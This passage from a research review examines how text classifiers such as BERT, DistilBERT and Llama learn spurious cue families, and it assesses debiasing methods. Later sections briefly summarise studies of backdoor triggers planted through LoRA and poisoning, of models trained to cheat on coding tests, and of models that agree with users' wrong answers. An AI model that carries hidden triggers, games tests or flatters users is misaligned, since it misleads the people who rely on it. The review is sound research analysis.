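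What BERT learned about the names is also uncertain. Pretraining probably gave country names similar representations, which fine-tuning could use. But the two lists may also differ in how familiar their names are. Most of the cities came from ChatGPT, which tends to produce famous ones, while the country list is nearly complete and includes obscure names. A classifier could partly separate the two lists by familiarity alone. Testing it on regions and rivers, or on little-known cities, would have helped show what it had learned.

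There is no matching test on trained names, so we cannot calculate what share of the effect carries over to held-out ones. This hardly matters for BERT, because the effect on new names is so large, but it matters a good deal for Llama3-8b, whose drop on Go Emotions was .191 for synonyms and .011 for places. Llama3-8b may not have used the place names at all, or it may have memorised the 210 training names without generalising to new ones. If it memorised them, the synonyms would look worse only because their test reused trained phrases. The first explanation seems more likely, since a model of that size can certainly distinguish countries from cities, but confirming it would require a test with trained names.

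Unseen names did lower the Llama 2 models' accuracy on Yelp, by .074 (7b) and .078 (13b), more than the .046 drop that "honestly" caused in Llama2-7b. So the spread to new members of a category occurs in both BERT and Llama 2, though it is much weaker in Llama 2.

### Families with no list of members

Two other parts of the benchmark use cues that can't be listed exhaustively. For the topic cue, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews rated for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and added a passage about either aroma or appearance to each one. The chance that the passage was about aroma rose from 0% at the lowest palate rating to 100% at the highest, and the passage's sentiment was random. BERT's macro F1 dropped by .128 on the reversed set, much less than for the places. The three Llama models' scores dropped by .010 to .019.

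The attached passages are sentences by real reviewers, so this comes closer to a cue in natural text. The classifier may still rely mostly on a few words, since passages about aroma tend to contain "smell" or "aroma", and passages about appearance often begin with "pours".

In a variant of this test, the aroma passage agreed with the palate rating in training and disagreed with it in the reversed set. BERT lost .211 and Llama3-8b lost .226, which is more than ten times Llama3-8b's loss from the bare topic. The cue in this variant is also harder to call spurious, because a classifier that cannot tell which sentences concern the palate would make the same errors after training on clean data. It would treat praise for the aroma as praise for the palate.

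For the style cues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrote texts to be formal or casual, or to imitate Shakespeare or Hemingway. On Go Emotions, the formality cue lowered BERT's score by .491 and Llama3-8b's by .315, while the imitations lowered them by .451 and .367 respectively. Llama3-8b was far more vulnerable to style than to place names. However, rewriting can change the opinion a text expresses, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the true labels of some middling reviews may have changed.

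### Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues tested three existing methods against the same cues. A2R and CR (causal rationalization) both select the parts of a text that seem responsible for the label and use those parts to classify it. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) first fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then gives more weight to examples from groups that are rare in the training data and retrains only the last layer.

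The table shows macro F1 on the reversed test set, followed by the drop in brackets, because a small drop means little if the classifier was poor to begin with.

| Cue | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one term | .314 (.310) | .438 (.098) | .324 (.208) | .329 (.309) |
| Yelp, 15 synonyms | .431 (.203) | .459 (.049) | .370 (.153) | .423 (.219) |
| Yelp, countries and cities | .318 (.334) | .501 (.004) | .383 (.172) | .354 (.289) |
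| Emotions, one term | .353 (.481) | .380 (.150) | .175 (.308) | .376 (.450) |
| Emotions, 15 synonyms | .489 (.337) | .367 (.161) | .286 (.160) | .371 (.448) |
| Emotions, countries and cities | .418 (.427) | .450 (.011) | .322 (.346) | .492 (.336) |

The drop alone can mislead. With the single term on Go Emotions, CR's drop is a third smaller than BERT's because CR started from a lower score. On the reversed set, CR's score is half of BERT's.

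A2R almost eliminates the effect of the place names. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because A2R selects whole sentences, so it can discard the separate sentence that contains the place name. If so, the result depends on how they planted the cue, and it would probably not hold if the name were in a sentence that also expresses an opinion. A2R's robustness also comes with lower performance on unmodified reviews, where it scores .487 and BERT scores .592 with the synonyms on Yelp.

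The methods help least against the synonyms. On Go Emotions all three do worse than ordinary BERT on the reversed set, and on Yelp only A2R does better, by .028. AFR drops more than BERT with the synonyms on both datasets, and less with the single term and the places. Zhou and colleagues report the same contrast in the SHAP values but don't explain it.

### How the size of a family might matter

BERT's training data included 150 countries, which may be why it generalised so well to new ones. A small linear model, not fitted to any experiment, illustrates the reasoning.

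Let each phrase have a vector

$$v_i = s + p_i$$

where $s$ is the part that all members of the family share and $p_i$ is private to one phrase. Assume that the private parts are unrelated to $s$ and to each other, so that their dot products are zero, and that each has $r$ times the squared length of $s$. A linear classifier that starts from zero and sees $k$ phrases equally often ends up with weights proportional to their average:

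$$w = \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

The effect of a phrase on the classifier's score is its dot product with $w$. For a held-out phrase only the shared part contributes, which gives $c\|s\|^2$. A trained phrase also matches its own private part in the average, so its effect is $c\|s\|^2(1+r/k)$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\text{held-out effect}}{\text{trained effect}} = \frac{1}{1+r/k}$$

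We set $r=9$, which means the phrases have much more to distinguish them than they have in common. The effects in the middle columns are in units of $c\|s\|^2$.

| Training phrases ($k$) | Effect of a trained phrase | Effect of a held-out phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.94 |

With the same amount of training, a larger family raises the ratio because the classifier memorises each trained phrase less, not because held-out phrases become more effective. Held-out phrases become more effective only if training continues until the trained ones reach a fixed effect, because the classifier then has to increase $c$, and the shared part grows with it. A network that fits its training labels closely is probably nearer to this second case.

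Under the model, we also learn little from the drop for synonyms. Fifteen unrelated phrases have no shared part, so each would have an effect of 0.6 instead of 1.6. A tester who looked only at trained phrases would see an effect either way.

When some phrases are much more common than others, their frequencies matter as well as their number. If phrase $j$ makes up a share $f_j$ of the insertions, $rf_j$ replaces $r/k$ for that phrase. In a family where "March" makes up half of the month mentions, the ratio of a held-out month to "March" is $1/(1+4.5)$, or 0.18, however many other months there are. Zhou and colleagues drew their phrases uniformly, but natural cue families are usually uneven.

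Fine-tuned networks may differ from this picture in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the vectors and can move a trained word away from its neighbours, as it moved "movie" but not "film". The private parts of phrases are also rarely unrelated. For example, "speaking candidly" shares a word with four other phrases on the list, so the response to it should be stronger than the formula predicts. A large network can also memorise exceptions that a linear classifier has to average out. Finally, learning slows once the network fits the labels, so a network that has memorised fifteen phrases gets little further training signal for learning what they share.

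BERT's result for the places is compatible with the model but doesn't determine $r$, because most of the effect would carry over to new countries at any value well below 150.

### Later models, and experiments that vary the number of phrasings

No study was found that repeated the synonym or category conditions with classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is the LoRA experiment by Mateos Salles and colleagues, whose planted tokens were dates, country names or HTML tags from a list of more than 100. When the planted tokens amounted to 10% of the affected texts, their 335-million-parameter model gained 3.95 points from dates at rank 64, 3.92 from countries and 4.26 from HTML tags. The gains were nearly equal even though the three families of tokens differ greatly in size. The comparison provides little evidence about unseen members, though, because most of the country names and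 tags in the test texts had already appeared in training.

Experiments with one training phrase correspond to $k=1$. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 classifier on a single cue phrase and tested it on 42 others. The response mostly carried over to phrases that shared a distinctive word with the training phrase, and much less to others of the same category.

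Research on generative models offers two looser comparisons. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text to react to a chosen phrase, either in its original wording alone or with five paraphrases added, and tested both versions on five held-out paraphrases. In the linear model with $r=9$, going from one wording to six would raise the ratio from 0.10 to 0.40. In the experiment, the detection rate on one of the models rose by an average of only 6.3 points over ten phrases, and one phrase, which gained 65.4 points, accounted for the whole increase. Three phrases showed no change and three did worse, one of them by 27.8 points. Adding wordings seems to have helped where the original generalised poorly, and to have made little consistent difference elsewhere.

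*User as Engram* (2026) stored facts about a user in a language model under one phrasing and then asked for them in other words. Across four facts with five held-out phrasings each, the model ranked the right answer first in 10 of 20 cases. The phrasings that worked were those that ended in the same words as the stored one. Storing a fact under all five phrasings made all five work, but they were then no longer held out.

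## Reviews that mention food, music or ambiance

A restaurant review can mention food without using the word "food", for example by complaining about the Thai steak. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied cues of this kind, which they call concepts, in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They left the reviews as people had written them, whereas Zhou, Tang and colleagues (the different team that planted "honestly" and the country names) attached a passage about aroma or appearance to each beer review.

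They used five datasets, four of which contain reviews. Amazon's shoe reviews and the restaurant reviews in CeBaB, a dataset drawn from the booking site OpenTable, have ratings from 0 to 4. IMDB's film reviews and Yelp's business reviews are labelled positive or negative. The fifth dataset, BoolQ, has yes/no questions about a passage of text.

### How ChatGPT labelled the concepts

CeBaB comes with human labels for whether a review mentions food, service or ambiance. For the other datasets, Zhou, Xu and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to identify the concepts in each text. From the most frequent ones, they picked concepts whose presence should not affect the correct answer, such as music for films and colour for shoes. They then used ChatGPT to label every text twice, with five worked examples in the prompt, and kept only the labels that matched.

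To check the labels, they had ChatGPT mark mentions of service in CeBaB. It agreed with the human labels in 90.4% of cases, compared with an average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators. They checked only this concept, and "style" or "comedy" may be harder to recognise than service. Random labelling errors would mix reviews that mention a concept with reviews that don't, making a shortcut look weaker than it is.

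### Filtering the training data and measuring Bias@C

For each concept, Zhou, Xu and colleagues built a biased training set by taking the texts that mentioned the concept and deleting those with the less common label. Most CeBaB reviews that mention food are positive (a rating of 3 or 4), so they deleted the negative reviews that mention food and kept the negative reviews that don't. Shoe size and Yelp service appeared more often in negative reviews, so they deleted the positive reviews that mentioned these concepts.

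They fine-tuned one classifier on the original data and one on the biased data, then measured both with Bias@C. Let $\Delta_i$ be the accuracy on texts with label $i$ that mention concept $C$, minus the accuracy on texts with label $i$ that don't. With $n$ labels,

$$\text{Bias@C} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i>j}(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)$$

With two labels, this is simply $\Delta_1-\Delta_0$. An invented example for food in Yelp reviews:

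| True label | Accuracy, mentions food | Accuracy, no food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (1) | 96% | 92% | +4 |
| Negative (0) | 84% | 90% | −6 |

Bias@C is $4-(-6)=10$ points, and the positive sign means that a mention of food favours the positive label. If the two labels are equally common, overall accuracy is 90% with food and 91% without it, so overall accuracy barely shows the effect. The same happened with music in IMDB, where DistilBERT's accuracy was 88.93% on reviews that mention music and 91.55% on the others, but Bias@C was 12.07. These figures imply that, when a review mentioned music, accuracy was about 3.4 points higher on positive reviews and 8.7 points lower on negative ones.

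With five ratings, the sum reduces to

$$0.4(\Delta_4-\Delta_0)+0.2(\Delta_3-\Delta_1)$$

The middle rating has zero weight, and the extreme ratings have twice the weight of the ratings next to them. Scores from the five-label datasets are therefore not on the same scale as those from IMDB and Yelp.

Bias@C also compares different reviews, not two versions of the same review. Negative film reviews that mention music may often praise the soundtrack before criticising everything else, which makes them harder for any classifier to label. Bias@C can therefore be above zero even if the classifier has not learned a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison only to choose which cues go on to the test with rewritten texts. They take texts that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and check whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often on these than when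 the cue is absent.

### Bias in DistilBERT and Llama 2

The table shows Bias@C in percentage points before and after filtering. In the biased training set, all remaining reviews with the concept had the label shown in the second column.

| Concept | Label kept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, biased | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
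| Shoes: colour | positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Shoes: style | positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp: price | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
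| CeBaB: food | positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| CeBaB: service | positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| CeBaB: ambiance | positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

After filtering, DistilBERT's bias shifted toward the sentiment of the remaining reviews for 11 of the 12 concepts, by as much as 15.65 points for food in CeBaB. Bias@C changed from positive to negative for service on Yelp and for shoe size, where the remaining reviews were negative. This is good evidence that DistilBERT used the concepts, because peculiarities of the test reviews, which did not change, cannot explain the shift.

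Music is the exception. Most IMDB reviews that mentioned music were already positive, so the filter had little to remove and Bias@C should have risen slightly. Instead, it fell by 3.82 points. Zhou, Xu and colleagues report no repeated fine-tuning runs, and this fall suggests that a change of three or four points for a single concept may just be variation between runs.

Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, also moved in the expected direction for 11 concepts, but its average shift towards the remaining label was only 1.8 points, compared with 6.3 for DistilBERT. It shifted by more than two points only for shoe size, shoe colour and CeBaB service.

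The shortcut was strongest where DistilBERT had trouble with the task. On BoolQ, it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly after training on the original data. The authors removed history questions with the answer "no" and country questions with the answer "yes" from the training data. Bias@C rose from 5.21 to 50.63 for history and fell from −1.22 to −18.90 for countries. On Yelp, where DistilBERT was right about 95% of the time, Bias@C shifted by about six points at most. BoolQ is also the smallest dataset, with 2,393 training texts, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as the difficulty. In Llama 2, the same BoolQ filters moved Bias@C by less than two points.

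The filter also shrinks the training set and makes one label more common overall, which can lower accuracy even if the model learns no shortcut. After biased training on CeBaB food, Llama 2's accuracy fell by about 12 points on reviews that don't mention food and 10 points on reviews that do, but Bias@C rose by only 0.63. A general tilt towards positive ratings would affect both groups and largely cancel out of Bias@C, which is an advantage of the measure.

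The values on the original data are harder to interpret. Zhou, Xu and colleagues take them as evidence that models learn concept shortcuts from standard benchmarks. However, GPT-3.5 saw only eight examples with balanced labels, and its Bias@C for style was 11.58, close to fine-tuned DistilBERT's 11.56. Its value for colour was 9.46. GPT-3.5 could have acquired these biases in pretraining, or shoe reviews that discuss style may be harder to rate when they are negative. Music is a better candidate for a learned shortcut, because DistilBERT's 12.07 is about twice the value for GPT-3.5 (6.40) or Llama 2 (5.35).

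None of these figures separately measures the effect of phrases that were absent from training. The Thai steak example shows how a shortcut might extend to new wordings, but the test sets were ordinary reviews, and most of those about food presumably contain words that also occurred in training. DistilBERT could have produced the shift in CeBaB by memorising a few hundred food words. Sorting the test reviews by whether their food words had appeared in the training data would have helped to show whether the model had memorised those words or generalised to new ones.

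### Biased examples in a prompt

A language model can also classify reviews without fine-tuning, using a few labelled examples in its prompt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight examples. In the biased prompts, the four that mentioned the concept had one label and the four that didn't had the other. In the balanced prompts, both labels were equally common in each group. They averaged the results over three sets of examples.

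The mean absolute Bias@C over the 12 review concepts was 3.65 with balanced prompts and 4.44 with biased ones. For food in CeBaB it rose from 0.66 to 3.24, but for music it fell from 6.40 to 5.45. Average accuracy dropped by less than one point. One suggested explanation for the small average increase in bias is that a few examples are not enough to form a strong shortcut. The choice of model could explain it just as well, because fine-tuning Llama 2 on thousands of biased reviews raised its mean absolute Bias@C by only 1.2 points.

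### Hiding the ten most associated words

If a concept shortcut were only a set of word shortcuts, hiding the words should remove it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this on the eight concepts whose Bias@C had been above 1. In the original training data, not the biased sets, they replaced the ten words most associated with each concept with a blank marker, then fine-tuned DistilBERT again.

They compared masking with a method that balances the labels among texts that mention the concept. For example, to get more negative reviews that mentioned food, they took negative reviews that didn't and had ChatGPT add a mention without changing the sentiment. ChatGPT added the sentence "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices" to a disappointed visitor's review of a zoo. They added these counterfactual edits to the training data until the labels were balanced.

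| Concept | Original data | Ten words masked | Counterfactual reviews added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | 2.11 | 1.88 | 1.20 |
| Shoes: colour | 1.38 | 5.94 | 2.06 |
| Shoes: style | 11.56 | 10.29 | 9.16 |
| IMDB: acting | 3.70 | 4.75 | 1.87 |
| IMDB: comedy | 2.51 | 1.08 | −0.32 |
| IMDB: music | 12.07 | 8.28 | 4.05 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 | 2.02 | 2.86 |
| Yelp: service | 2.44 | 1.02 | 0.39 |
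| Mean absolute value | 4.90 | 4.41 | 2.74 |

Masking lowered average Bias@C by only about half a point, and it raised Bias@C for colour and acting. The counterfactual reviews lowered the average by 2.16 points and did better than masking for seven of the eight concepts. They also raised average accuracy on texts that mention the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%. Deleting reviews to balance the labels gave an average Bias@C of about 3.4.

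The authors conclude that a concept shortcut is more than a shortcut on a few tokens. They are probably right, and this matters for anyone who hopes to remove a cue family with a word list. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because the ten words were a poor sample of each family.

The authors ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(t,c)=\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

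Here $p(t)$ is the share of texts that contain word $t$, $p(c)$ is the share that mention concept $c$, and $p(t,c)$ is the share that do both. PMI favours rare words. Suppose 30% of shoe reviews mention colour. "Taupe" occurs in 20 reviews, all of which mention colour, while "black" occurs in 5,000, 90% of which mention colour. The ratio inside the logarithm is 3.33 for "taupe" and 3 for "black", so "taupe" ranks higher, even though masking it changes only 20 reviews while masking "black" changes 5,000.

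The published lists seem to reflect this preference. The ten words for colour include "taupe", "maroon", "greenish" and "champagne", but not "black", "brown" or "red". Those for style include "swedish", "yearround" and the string "(55)". The masking may have left most mentions of the concept untouched, and the authors don't report how many it removed. Masking a longer list of common words might have removed much more of the bias. One could test this by masking the 10, 100 and 1,000 most useful words in turn and seeing where the bias levels off.

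Variation between runs is another possible explanation. The average includes a rise of 4.56 points for colour and a fall of 3.79 for music, which is almost the same size as the fall after *more* biased training on music. The other six concepts fell by 0.8 points on average. Masking may also be unable to reduce the part of Bias@C that comes from difficult test reviews. Style still had a bias above 9 even with counterfactual reviews added, so either the method left most of the shortcut in place or the shortcut was smaller than the original value indicated.

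The Llama 2 results further weaken the case against word lists. Averaged over ten concepts, the model's absolute Bias@C fell from 4.19 to 2.98 with masking and to 2.90 with counterfactual reviews. For music, masking lowered the bias from 5.35 to 2.68, while counterfactual reviews raised it to 8.01. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe the Llama 2 results as similar to those for DistilBERT, but counterfactual reviews clearly outperformed masking only in DistilBERT. I found no repeat of the masking test with newer models.

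Adding counterfactual reviews still has a practical advantage over masking, because it requires only the name of the concept and ChatGPT supplies the wordings. But this could introduce new cues. All the added sentences about food in negative reviews come from ChatGPT, so a classifier might learn to associate ChatGPT's style with negative reviews. The sentence about the zoo's cafe is also mildly critical, and such sentences may teach the classifier about complaints as well as weaken the link between food and praise.

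### Do similar embeddings explain the shortcut?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that a concept shortcut arises because a model gives similar embeddings to different expressions of one concept. In the linear model of the previous section, this similarity is the shared part $s$ of the phrase vectors.

As evidence, they took the words most associated with size, colour and style, left out those with special characters, and ran each word alone through a DistilBERT fine-tuned on shoe reviews. They grouped the resulting embeddings by cosine distance and found four small clusters that largely matched the three concepts.

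The clusters show that the classifier could have used the embeddings for a shared shortcut, but not that it did. Words for colours should already be close together after pretraining, and the paper doesn't compare the clusters with those in DistilBERT before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also create clusters. In the experiment by Chew and colleagues, for example, it moved "movie" close to "disappointing". Some of the closeness may therefore be a result of the shortcut rather than its cause.

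A better test would insert colour words that never occurred in training into neutral reviews and check whether the words closest to the trained ones in the last layer shift the prediction most. Even if they did, this closeness might not cause the shift, since an earlier layer may already have detected the concept.

### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting, a method from 2025, deals with an unwanted cue by adding an instruction to the training prompts that describes the cue and asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when using the model. Two teams published the idea at the same time under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested it on the ambiance concept in CeBaB.

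Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer with a review's rating from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. This links the concept to the rating more strongly than the biased sets of Zhou, Xu and colleagues, where reviews without the concept could have any rating. In a reversed test set, the reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings. Wichers and colleagues computed accuracy for each rating separately and averaged the results, over at least 10 training runs.

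The most successful instructions described the correlation, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best one recovered most of the accuracy lost on the reversed set through biased training. The accuracies appear only in a bar chart, so the exact gain is not available. Even the worst of the six instructions did much better than leaving the training prompts unchanged and adding a warning at test time.

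This version of the experiment provides little evidence about cue families. Each prompt listed the review's concepts after the text, as in "Review categories: food, service", to make the correlation easier to learn. The word "ambiance" was therefore in the prompt whenever the cue was present, and Llama 3 could rely on that one word without recognising ambiance in the review itself.

In a second experiment, Wichers and colleagues used food as the concept and left out the list, so the model had to recognise food from the review's own words. Inoculation again did significantly better on the reversed set than all the methods they compared it with. A single sentence, "Reviews mentioning food always have a sentiment score of 3 or 4", covered steak, salsa and any other food. They did not test food words that were absent from training, but the result shows that a developer can weaken a model's reliance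 on an open-ended family of cues without listing its members.

The instruction has to name the right concept. In the ambiance experiment, instructions that gave food or shoe size as the reason for the higher ratings did much worse. The exact wording can matter too. In an experiment on models that agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

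Wichers and colleagues explain the method with a simple model. Let $T^*$ be the level of cue reliance that the training labels reward, and $T_s$ the level that the untrained model already shows when it receives the instruction. Fine-tuning with the instruction then changes reliance under ordinary prompts by

$$k\,(T^*-T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the labels reward a reliance of 80 on some scale, and the untrained model shows 5 without the instruction and 65 with it. If $k=1$, ordinary fine-tuning adds 75 points and inoculated fine-tuning adds only 15. The instruction has already produced most of the behaviour, so training has less to teach.

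The model predicts that the instructions with the strongest effect before training will protect best. On the ambiance data, the correlation between effect before training and protection was 0.90. This figure includes neutral and irrelevant instructions, which should score low on both measures, so it may overstate how well a developer could choose between several sensible wordings.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied generated text. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, a marker in the prompt triggered harmful answers. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without identifying the marker, prevented much of this effect. This is encouraging for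 cue families, since a developer may know that a cue exists without knowing its wordings.

Some of these gains may arise only because the test prompt differs from the training prompts, which could be enough to make a model ignore the cue. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can stop learned behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. This effect cannot explain most of the ambiance result, because the sentences about food and shoe size were also fixed prompts and did much worse.

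An inoculated model may still be able to use the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model at test time that ambiance goes with higher ratings, it was less accurate on the reversed set than a model trained without inoculation. In generative models, prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour can also trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still gave harmful answers under some harmless system prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute such failures to using one instruction for all training examples, which can also weaken the behaviour the developer wants. Nobody has tested whether harmless prompts can also trigger the shortcut in an inoculated review classifier.

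### The ambiance cue in newer models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted the ambiance cue in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. They then tried to remove it with consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. They excluded runs in which the first round of fine-tuning did not produce the unwanted behaviour, so their results show that newer models can learn the cue, but not how readily.

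Most of the methods trained the model on new answers it had generated and, in some cases, selected or revised. This reduced reliance on the cue in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance. If a model follows the cue in every attempt, agreement between those attempts does not reduce its reliance on the cue.

One method instead pairs a clean prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue, and trains the model to give its clean answer to both. This is close to a requirement that Veitch and colleagues formalise. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour by 13.2 points on average, and helped in 70% of 20 runs. A variant that matched the model's internal activations increased the behaviour by 9.5 points on average, and helped in only 30% of runs. Neither result was statistically significant. On models that had learned to cheat on coding tests and similar tasks, however, both methods helped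 in at least 95% of runs.

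## Gender, topic and style in real classification tasks

Ordinary texts often contain a cue family that no researcher planted. A biography may indicate its subject's gender by calling her "she" in one sentence and mentioning her husband in the next. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations from a web archive and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, so that the classifiers had to rely on the rest of the text. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

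### Deleting names and pronouns from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three classifier designs. The first recorded which words a biography contains. The second averaged the words' fastText embeddings, which were pretrained on web text. The third was a recurrent network that started from the same embeddings and used attention weights to set how much each word contributes to the prediction.

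"Bias in Bios" measured the gender gap in each occupation as the percentage of its women the classifier identified correctly minus the percentage of its men. The word-based classifier correctly identified 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. In general, the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifiers did on its women relative to its men.

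One test of whether gendered words caused some of this was to remove first names from the test biographies and swap words such as "he" and "she". This changed 5.5% of the predictions made by the word-based classifier, 12.2% of those made by the classifier using averaged embeddings and 4.6% of those made by the recurrent network.

They then deleted first names and eleven words ("he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms") from all the biographies and trained again. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gender gaps shrank but stayed large in some occupations.

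| Classifier | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

We can't work out from the correlations what fraction of the gap remained, because they would be the same if every gap had halved. The gaps appear only in charts.

The edited biographies still contained information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. The word-based classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

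In occupation prediction, a network trained on biographies with the strongest gender cues deleted gave the word "women" more attention, in every occupation, than a network trained on the full biographies. This suggests that deleting the strongest cues made the classifier rely more on weaker ones. However, a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word changes the prediction, and nobody tested whether deleting "women" would change it.

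De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a check that comes close to a test on held-out phrases. They gave full biographies to the network that had never seen "she" in training, and it paid much more attention to "she" than the network that had trained on the word. They attribute this to the pretrained embeddings, which let the network respond to words missing from its training data. If they are right, a shortcut learned from words like "mother" extended to a pronoun. Alternatively, ordinary training may teach a network to ignore a word as common as "she", and this network was never trained on it. Comparing "she" with an equally common genderless word that was also deleted from the training data would have helped to separate the two explanations.

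### Switching off gender inside the model

A developer who deletes words needs to know which ones to delete. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which looks for the cue in the model's activations instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

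Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. Most features are inactive on any one text, which tends to make them easier to interpret than single neurons. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the features don't capture.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on an extreme selection from the same biographies. They trained a linear classifier on frozen Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using only male professors and female nurses. Nothing in these labels distinguishes profession from gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT then has four steps:

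1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to female-related words in women's biographies. They kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN".
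3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses.

The gender column below gives how often the prediction matches the person's gender, if "professor" is taken to mean a man and "nurse" a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of four groups |
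|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the accuracy on a reversed test set can be calculated from the first two columns. The original classifier must have been right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures are about 95% and 91%.

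The keyword baseline represents each biography only by its similarity to words such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the neuron baseline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons most involved in predicting gender. This gave the neuron baseline an advantage over SHIFT, but it still did worse.

They later repeated the experiment with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Switching off 43 features raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining brought it to 95.0%. Better autoencoders can reduce the need for retraining. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), before retraining, specialised autoencoders raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, their advantage was only half a point.

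### Would deleting the words have been enough?

An online post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task is too easy to show SHIFT's value. Zeroing just the 10 features right after Pythia's embedding layer, before the model combines words with their context, gave 85.6% accuracy. Zeroing the other 45 gave 84%, with a worst-group accuracy of only 58.5%. The circuit diagram by Marks and colleagues fits this account, since many of its features detect gendered pronouns or names.

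Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the training biographies worked as well as SHIFT when the classifier used Pythia's first layer, though the SHIFT experiment used the fourth. A first-layer classifier trained on the edited texts reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group. On the fourth layer, deletion reached 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. So a developer could match SHIFT here without an autoencoder, but would also have to choose a suitable layer.

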